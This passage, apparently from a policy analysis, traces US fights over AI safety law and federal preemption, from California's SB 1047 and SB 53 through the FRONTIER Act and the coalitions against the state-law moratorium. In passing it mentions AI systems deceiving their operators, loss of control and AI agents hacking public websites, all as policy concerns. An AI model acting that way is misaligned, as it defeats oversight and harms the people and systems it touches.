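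Political scientists disagree about whether such deals are good for anyone else. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that vote trading lets people with strong feelings on an issue win concessions from people who care little about it. William Riker and Steven Brams replied in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that each trade can harm people outside it, and that a series of trades can leave everyone worse off, including the traders. In a trade over preemption, the outsiders include state legislators and anyone who relies on a state law that the deal removes.

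### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Both bills included CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, to win support, but they imposed very different safety duties.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction |
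| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Yes, if the legislature funds it | Yes, if the legislature funds it |

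SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, which would have let courts judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. SB 53 mainly requires a developer to publish its own plan and follow it.

CalCompute would give researchers and start-ups cheaper access to computing power. Under both bills, a group within a state agency would design the cluster only after the legislature set aside money for the work, so the bills themselves supplied no computers.

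The promise brought in at least one partner, Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power and favours public computing. It co-sponsored both bills alongside AI safety groups. CalCompute was in SB 53 from the start. In early 2025 the bill contained little else except protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents that summer. When Newsom signed the bill, his office listed CalCompute under "innovation".

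But CalCompute was in both bills, so it can't explain why one failed and the other passed. It also failed to win over some of the people it was meant to help. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had long campaigned for public computing for universities, argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt academic research. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, none of which needed a state computing cluster, also fought the bill.

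SB 53's lighter duties better explain why some AI companies accepted it after withholding support from SB 1047. Anthropic said in 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which required roughly what the company already did. OpenAI and Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, expressed polite approval when SB 53 was signed. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups still objected to SB 53.

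Newsom's stated reason for the veto does less to explain why he signed SB 53, because that bill also singles out models by the computing power used to train them. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 followed that advice closely, so Newsom could sign it without seeming to reverse course. Two bills are too few to separate the effect of lighter duties from the effect of the experts' report, especially since the experts argued for lighter duties in it.

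The concession weakened the safety duties. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones plan that describes its precautions in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

### Preemption without a trade

The Trump administration first tried to preempt state AI laws without giving safety advocates anything in return. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on such laws. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money under the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

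In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard on the grounds of competitiveness. It wrote in its framework that state laws must not conflict with the country's strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). It added that a patchwork of state laws would undermine the country's ability to lead "in the global AI race" (Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, 2026). In the framework, the White House also proposed protections for children and limits on energy costs, but opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

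An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make state lawmakers wary of regulating AI. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports much like California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

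Other states kept working on their own laws, and by early June Illinois legislators had approved annual audits. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports, citing someone familiar with the industry's thinking, that the order had disappointed many companies and that they were "growing impatient". OpenAI began to argue for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on the state laws instead of simply cancelling them. In terms of the worked example, having no bill was becoming worse for the companies, so they were willing to make concessions to get one.

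### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte had supported the ten-year moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic revealed in April 2026 how well its Mythos model could carry out cyberattacks. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

Obernolte accepted binding duties on large developers, and Trahan accepted a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

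Three states had already passed similar duties, but Bullock argues that advocates would still gain from the draft because a federal agency could make the duties work. Under the Illinois law, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law says little about how to conduct an audit, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. The draft would have let CAISI license auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke bad auditors' licences. The Commerce Department could also have set a minimum standard for safety plans, which a plan like xAI's might not have met. These gains depend on the department being willing to use its powers, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

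What the states would lose was less clear. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, sorts state laws into three groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, letting state attorneys general help enforce the federal version. It would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, and it would preserve laws on how people use AI. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish "federalized" laws from preempted ones.

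Bullock expects that courts would have read the ban more broadly than Trahan's office did. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Supreme Court held that this ban in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations. By the same reasoning, a state law about selling or using a chatbot might count as regulating its development if companies could comply only by training the model differently. The federal ban might then block some state laws that protect children from chatbots.

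Bullock worries even more about laws that states have not yet written. More capable models will probably bring more serious risks, and states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. Three years of preemption could therefore block stricter rules just when people wanted them. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone had proposed, but concludes that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

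Most reactions fitted the top row of the worked example, in which preemption is too broad for the safety side. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to its preemption clause, as did the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the preemption clause, and some conservatives opposed it too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

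### Does preemption help the country compete?

FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, defended preemption by arguing that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws.

That argument is weak for the state laws on frontier safety. Only three states have such laws, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. If Scott Alexander is right that rules like SB 53 shorten American developers' lead over China by only days or weeks, Congress can't save much time by removing them. The federal bill would also replace them with similar duties.

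The argument is stronger for state AI laws as a whole. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Only a handful of the 131 laws regulate how companies build frontier models, so even if the estimate is right, most of the benefit would come from overriding rules on the use of AI, which the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have left in place.

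Narrower federal preemption of state AI laws is easier for safety advocates to accept but does less for competitiveness. A Republican who wants preemption in order to beat China therefore has little reason to accept safety duties in exchange for a narrow version.

### Eleven bills and the FRONTIER Act

As a single bill, the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, and any of their chairs could have held it up, so Obernolte and Trahan split it. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety duties went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In September, Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing on that bill, according to Saxena.

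Splitting the large draft into separate bills made the popular parts easier to pass, but it also made it easier to leave out the safety duties. Research money and help for workers had been inducements to support the whole draft. After the split, a member who wanted them no longer had to vote for audits. Obernolte suggested recombining the bills for a vote in December, which would have restored the link. The FRONTIER Act kept the central trade of safety duties for preemption.

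The act's terms were much better for the states. Section 9 would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers in the three areas where the act creates its own duties: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would not affect state laws on children, the use of AI or government purchasing. Bullock had called this one-to-one preemption and predicted that it would lead most of the AI safety community to support the bill or at least stay neutral.

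The prediction proved fairly accurate. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office, reports that Public Knowledge endorsed the new bill after opposing the June draft. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a set of comments from Trahan's office. The office naturally chose favourable comments, but several included reservations. CCIA was not among the organisations quoted.

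The preemption was narrower, but in exchange it would no longer expire after three years. Companies would also gain protection from sudden federal action. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency orders that the act authorises. A developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and then appeal to a court. This protection was valuable to any company with a frontier model, because in June the administration had used export controls in a way that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. A future administration might still try to restrict a model on other grounds.

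The act would also spare more companies from continuous outside assessment. The June draft required such assessment of developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would require it only of those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Smaller developers with at least $1 billion in such spending would have a yearly audit of whether they followed their own plans.

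The main criticism concerns timing. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that preemption would begin at once, while the market for independent assessors would take years to set up. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give existing large developers a year to publish their first safety plans and arrange their first audits. Companies would therefore get preemption before safety advocates got the plans and audits in return. Companies would then have less reason to care whether the Commerce Department finished its rules. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

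The replacement might also leave gaps. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the act never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all the work to a new under secretary of commerce. That official could raise the act's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but not lower it. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the threshold, so the act might not cover them. States that had given up their power to add duties probably could not fill the gap.

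ARI also dislikes the act's definition of acceptable risk, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer, which profits from the release, would make that judgement first.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, discussed stronger duties than those in the House bill. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, similar to one in SB 1047, to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could ask for proof of those steps and send government auditors to test the models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts. In return, states would no longer be able to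 enforce their own laws on certain AI risks.

Thune, who decided what reached the Senate floor, said Congress could set such guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Republicans usually argued the opposite. The talks had still stalled by 29 September, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

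Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that one dispute was about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had also raised concerns publicly. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, treated her concerns as a sign of trouble over how far the bill should go.

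Trump made a deal less attractive to both parties by suggesting in mid-September that existing laws were enough. Republicans who accepted a duty of care would anger opponents of regulation and might get no preemption in return, because Trump might not sign the bill. Cruz also had another possible trade, because Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating to exchange preemption for children's online safety laws, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. Republicans did not need to make both concessions to get preemption.

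As early as June, many Democrats preferred to legislate after the election, when they might have more control over what passed. They were right about the election, so waiting now looks like a good decision for anyone who wanted stronger safety duties, provided that no disaster happens first and Trump eventually signs a bill.

Democrats sometimes make a deal even when they might soon win a majority. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged House Democrats to hold out for a better version of the energy permitting bill once they controlled Congress. Forty-six of them voted for the existing bill anyway, and it passed 249–176, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). But the text of that bill was finished and the president had promised to sign it, neither of which was true of the Senate's AI bill.

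### The September accord and Anthropic's bill

The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with Trump in September relied mostly on voluntary measures such as safety audits. It has the advantage of requiring no concessions from safety advocates, since it leaves every state law in force. But companies face no fine for breaking their voluntary promises, and the accord doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it.

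The accord also makes it easier for a president to argue that a new law is unnecessary, since the companies have already signed commitments. But they still have no protection from state laws, which Congress can offer, so they have a reason to seek a federal bill.

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, which would bring back the problem Bullock sees in Illinois, where a company can look for an easy auditor. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary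 issue an order first and defend it afterwards, which could matter a great deal if a dangerous model were about to be released.

A decent argument for involving a court first is that an official who dislikes a developer could otherwise shut down its main product for weeks. This applies especially to a company that the administration had just treated roughly. The clause overriding some state laws is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public support for the Illinois audit law. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the clause.

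### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", meaning it would override only state laws less protective than the federal act. Trahan has not released the full text. The table compares this version with the earlier proposals.

| Proposal | Safety advocates get | Companies get | States get or lose |
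|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Limits on release, audits, reasonable care | Little | California gets a strict law and a plan for CalCompute |
| SB 53 | Published plans, incident reports | Duties close to what they already do | California gets a lighter law and the same plan |
| December 2025 order | Nothing | Federal lawsuits against state AI laws | Risk lawsuits and the loss of broadband money |
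| Great American AI Act draft | Plans, incident reports, licensed assessors | Three years without state laws on AI development | Lose those laws, but can help enforce the federal ones |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | One lasting set of rules on catastrophic risk, and a defined process for emergency orders | Lose frontier safety laws, keep most others |
| Senate talks | Duty of care, government tests, power to block models | Court review, no state laws on certain risks | Lose laws on those risks |
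| September accord | Voluntary audits | No new legal duties | Keep all their laws |
| Anthropic's bill | Outside evaluation, blocking through a court | Protection from orders without a judge, fewer state laws | Lose some laws |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Federal duties and stronger state laws | A common minimum, but no uniform standard | Keep any law stronger than the federal one |

The revision removes most of what Obernolte and other Republicans were getting, a single national standard. If the federal rules are only a floor, a company operating nationwide has to follow them and also the strictest state's rules on each subject. In the worked example, this is the bottom row, which the 20 advocates of light regulation reject.

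Companies would lose little immediately, because the three state laws resemble each other and the federal bill. They wanted protection from laws that states might pass in 2028 or 2030. Safety advocates place a high value on keeping those future laws possible. Preemption is therefore a poor thing to trade, because a good trade requires each side to give up something it values less than the other side does. The sides could still agree if their expectations differed, for example if companies feared many harsh state laws and advocates doubted that states would pass them.

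Companies would keep some benefits if Trahan retains the July limits on emergency orders. A strict federal minimum might also reduce the demand for further state laws. But the "more protective" wording could lead to new lawsuits. A state might require tougher audits than the federal act but allow more time to report an incident, and Congress would have to say who decides whether that law is more protective overall.

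Democrats will have a comfortable House majority in January, so Trahan needs Republicans there less than before. But Senate Republicans can still filibuster the bill, and Trump, who has repeatedly asked for preemption, can veto it. A floor could therefore pass the House without becoming law. Trahan could also use it as an opening position, then concede some preemption in return for stricter duties.

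One possible compromise would follow the Clean Air Act, which Trahan's office cited in June as a model for sharing enforcement with the states. That law lets California set stricter standards for new cars with federal permission, and other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own. A similar rule for AI would leave companies with at most two sets of duties, and states could still raise the standard when models became more dangerous. Congress could also delay preemption until federal assessors had started work, so that neither side had to make its concession first.

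## Joining safety to children, jobs and distrust of technology companies

A year before members of Congress offered safety duties in exchange for preemption, AI companies almost got a form of preemption without such duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters had cited the race with China. Opponents talked mostly about children, musicians, states' rights and the power of technology companies, and seldom about catastrophe.

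Concern for children, worry about jobs and distrust of technology companies are the main alternatives to competitiveness as issues to link with AI safety. So far, they have helped much more to stop a measure that safety advocates disliked than to pass one the advocates wanted.

### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Enacting a measure takes more agreement than blocking one, because supporters have to agree on a text, while opponents need to agree only that the measure is worse than current law.

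Suppose the hypothetical 100-member legislature votes on a moratorium. It fails, with 40 members in favor and 60 against. The opponents are 25 members who want to protect children from chatbots, 20 who think states should make their own laws, and 15 safety advocates. The safety advocates then propose the Model Testing Act. The 25 who want to protect children agree to support it, but the 20 who favor state laws don't want any federal law on AI. The act gets 40 votes and fails.

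In the spatial model, all 60 prefer the status quo to the moratorium, but they disagree about whether to change the status quo and in which direction. Another reason to oppose a measure can only help the people blocking it. But a new partner in a coalition trying to pass a measure usually wants its own clause, which may drive away someone else.

Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, is a real example of the 20. He opposed the moratorium because he thought states should be free to experiment, but he also had no faith in Congress's "ability to write laws here", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI provision in ‘big, beautiful bill’ splits Republicans*. That lack of faith is just as good a reason to vote against a federal testing law.

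### How the moratorium lost

The House put a flat ban on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there.

Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but requires each provision to affect the budget directly. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban on state AI regulation a condition for receiving federal money that many Republicans wanted for their states. States could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years, as The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) explains. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of federal broadband funding at risk.

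The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The opponents had little in common:

- Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect children and her state's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying a musician's voice without consent.
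- Josh Hawley, long a critic of large technology companies, said he had thought Republicans were "the party of individual rights".
- Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass child-protection rules on AI. Her legislature would not meet again for two years, so it could not have repaired them.
- Seventeen Republican governors endorsed "American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect their citizens.
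- Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, was suing a chatbot company that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.
- Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, called the provision a gift to Big Tech.

Greene came closest to a safety argument, saying that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years. Cantwell's staff presented the variety of objections as a strength in a press release titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

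The filibuster didn't apply, so opponents needed a majority to remove the provision. The Texas Tribune named four Republicans as the firmest opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Johnson and Rand Paul of Kentucky. If all 47 Senate Democrats joined them, they would have 51 votes.

Cruz tried to win Blackburn over. On 29 June the two agreed on a version that lasted five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. But a law was exempt only if it did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock pointed out that this condition probably undid the exemption. The ELVIS Act applies almost entirely to AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Companies could also have sued to find out what the phrase meant.

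Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts a popular right-wing podcast, was among those who contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Blackburn abandoned the deal on the night of 30 June and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. When the Senate voted after four in the morning, even Cruz supported removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed it.

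The 99 votes greatly overstate the opposition. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a children's advocate who thought hours before the vote that the moratorium might survive. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. Once it was clear that the moratorium would lose, senators had nothing to gain by defending it.

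Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle, but said Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed federal ones on children's safety and privacy, in a statement reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). By September 2026 Blackburn was negotiating over a trade of preemption for such federal laws. In October Cantwell released a framework that includes federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). So the two sponsors of the winning amendment now had different federal laws in mind, and their ally Johnson had doubted that Congress should write one.

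### What the conservative wing wants

In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. The bill would require developers of frontier models, defined as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

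The bill would require developers to take part in the programme, but nothing in its text would stop them from releasing a model that does badly in the tests. The department would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days. It would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

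The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" broadly enough to include almost everyone's worries about AI. It covers loss of control, deception by an AI system, use by foreign enemies, threats to infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This is a clever way to build a coalition, but laboratory tests that can check whether a model deceives its operators can't easily predict how many jobs it will destroy. Hawley and Blumenthal leave the permanent rules for later, which also postpones the argument about which of these dangers matters most.

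The Senate sent the bill to Cruz's committee. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, now citing AI agents that had hacked public websites, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

Support for testing had also grown outside Congress. In 2026 a group of conservatives asked Trump for an executive order requiring safety tests before companies release the most capable models, with government audits like those in aviation and nuclear power. Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight* lists Bannon and Amy Kremer of the advocacy group Humans First among the signatories. The signatories also included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, both AI safety groups. The letter is therefore better evidence of an alliance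 than that the right had changed its mind on its own. Trump's order in June and accord in September both kept testing voluntary.

Hawley also wants companies to be liable for reckless design, and users for reckless deployment, when an AI agent causes harm. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, most of the other Republicans on his subcommittee stayed closer to Trump's position. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about AI but said the country must not "fall behind China", and Rick Scott of Florida argued much the same, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

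Conservatives have had more success with children's bills. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 for Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors. Senators had first narrowed the bill to reach agreement. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that they limited mandatory age checks to companion chatbots and dropped a rule that would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with minors.

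In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved Cruz's own chatbot bill, which relies on parental controls. According to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, the bill's supporters ranged from the America First Policy Institute to the American Federation of Teachers, and included Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, a youth group active in AI safety.

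The two chambers struggle to agree even on protecting children. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. In 2026 the House passed its own version, which Blackburn called "toothless" and said the Senate would never accept, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Since disputes over wording can stall even such a popular cause, a bill on frontier models probably won't pass more easily. The chatbot bills also do nothing about catastrophic risk. Safety groups that support them may earn goodwill, but as with the chip bills, they have not gotten frontier rules in return.

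### Where conservatives and safety advocates disagree

Some religious conservatives object to superintelligence even if it could be made safe. Joe Allen, a writer who works with Bannon, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among the most "blasphemous" things a person could do. A safety advocate who would accept superintelligence once researchers knew how to control it can campaign with Allen for a pause, but the two would disagree about when to end it.

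Other conservatives want much less regulation than safety advocates do. Paxton wants Texas to remain a "light touch" state with protections for children, and the Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly".

The alliance also divides over jobs. A rule to protect jobs may restrict the businesses that use AI, whereas most frontier safety rules apply to the companies that build it. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control may be happy for offices and hospitals to adopt today's AI quickly.

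International agreements are another difficulty. Many people who want AI development stopped think that stopping it requires a treaty with China, but about six in ten Republicans told Fox News that the United States should act on its own. That position doesn't appear to be fixed, since some conservative men in Engagious's focus groups supported a binding agreement.

### The dispute over a broad movement

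Supporters of a broad movement argue that safety advocates are weak on their own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing outreach for Humans First, argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money unless they ally with groups that have power of their own. McCoy blames lost jobs, surveillance and harm to children on the same few unaccountable billionaires, who operate without guardrails. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, calls these issues "side roads" to the same destination.

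Anton Leicht argued against building a movement for AI safety in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). His first objection is that useful safety policy keeps changing as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now have an obsolete demand, and its members might see any change as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. AI safety has no comparable count, so the movement's founders would struggle to explain why members should want something new. Jobs, the environment or general anger at companies could then dominate the movement, and a politician could satisfy it with a law that did nothing about catastrophic risk.

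Leicht also worries about guilt by association, a risk that Sherman's own career illustrates. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Having many allies like that would hurt safety groups that depend on being credible with officials. Transformer replies that organised politics gives angry people a better option than violence, and that decades of climate campaigning did not lead to a wave of attacks on oil executives.

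McCoy's side sees the moratorium's defeat as proof that a broad alliance wins. Leicht thinks the alliance won because senators believed the opposition was genuine, and that a movement built with safety donors' money would have let Cruz dismiss the callers as paid. Leicht's argument is only partly convincing. Days before the vote, The Texas Tribune reported that the Alliance for Secure AI was launching paid advertisements aimed at conservatives and that Americans for Responsible Innovation was lobbying senators. Cruz did blame "outside interests", but it made no difference. However, those groups were helping politicians such as Hawley who already had their own objections. A new movement would not have that protection, and Humans First, which has both a MAGA organiser and a head of left-wing outreach, may be easier to attack as artificial.

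In October 2025 Leicht extended the argument to populist politicians. Senators can propose bold bills at little political risk while they aren't governing, so the Hawley–Blumenthal bill may be an "incidental" commitment that its sponsors would abandon once in power. Hawley was still pushing for the bill a year later, which is weak evidence against this, but he still wasn't governing. Leicht preferred a deal with the "tech right", the Silicon Valley wing of Trump's coalition, because its members at least understand the technology.

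Leicht's alternative to a movement is a collection of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular concern. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University suggested another option, which is to find policies that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms can each support for their own reasons. Their examples include independent audits, incident reports, clear liability and better ways to measure what AI can do. Supporters of an audit law would still have to agree on what the auditors check.

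### Conflationary alliances

The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls alliances that depend on avoiding that conversation "conflationary alliances". In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), he describes asking about 30 people what they meant by "consciousness". They gave well over a dozen answers, including introspection, being awake, and feeling pleasure and pain, and most were surprised to hear what others meant. Yet nearly all agreed that consciousness was valuable.

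Critch calls this a conflationary alliance. The more meanings a word has, the more people can agree that what it refers to is important. If somebody defines the word precisely, the alliance breaks into factions, so members tend to resist definitions, deliberately or from habit. The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so they are weak evidence about consciousness, but the idea doesn't depend on them.

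Critch mentions "safety" as another possible case without arguing for it, and it fits quite well. A parent may call an AI safe if it won't encourage a child to self-harm, a China hawk if spies can't steal it, and a safety advocate if its developers can keep control of it. All three can sign a letter calling for "safe AI" and then discover that a bill's definition covers only one of their concerns. "Competitiveness", with its three meanings, carries the same risk.

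Members of the coalition against the moratorium, by contrast, were open about their separate reasons for joining. Because nobody had misunderstood the others' aims, they didn't feel cheated when their partners later wanted different laws. Safety advocates can likewise avoid a conflationary alliance by telling partners which danger they have in mind, though they may end up with fewer partners.

### Can China hawks and opponents of AI development work together?

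The two links attract different people. The table gives the usual pattern, and individual politicians often depart from it.

| Group | Linking safety to competitiveness | Linking safety to children, jobs and distrust of companies |
|---|---|---|
| China hawks | Attracts them, especially on chips | Little effect, unless the rules seem to slow American AI |
| Populist conservatives | Attracts some, but they distrust the companies that benefit | Attracts them strongly |
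| Unions and consumer groups | Little effect | Attracts them strongly |
| Frontier companies | Attracts them if the rules also burden rivals | Repels them, especially on liability |
| Advocates of light regulation | Often lets them argue against rules | Repels them, except on some children's bills |
| People who want AI development stopped | Repels them if it means racing | Attracts them, though the resulting rules may fall far short |

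An advocate can link safety to both competitiveness and concerns such as jobs, but each audience also hears what the advocate tells the other. If a safety group promises faster American AI, a union may doubt its concern for workers. A China hawk may doubt everything the group says about China if it also calls for a halt to AI development.

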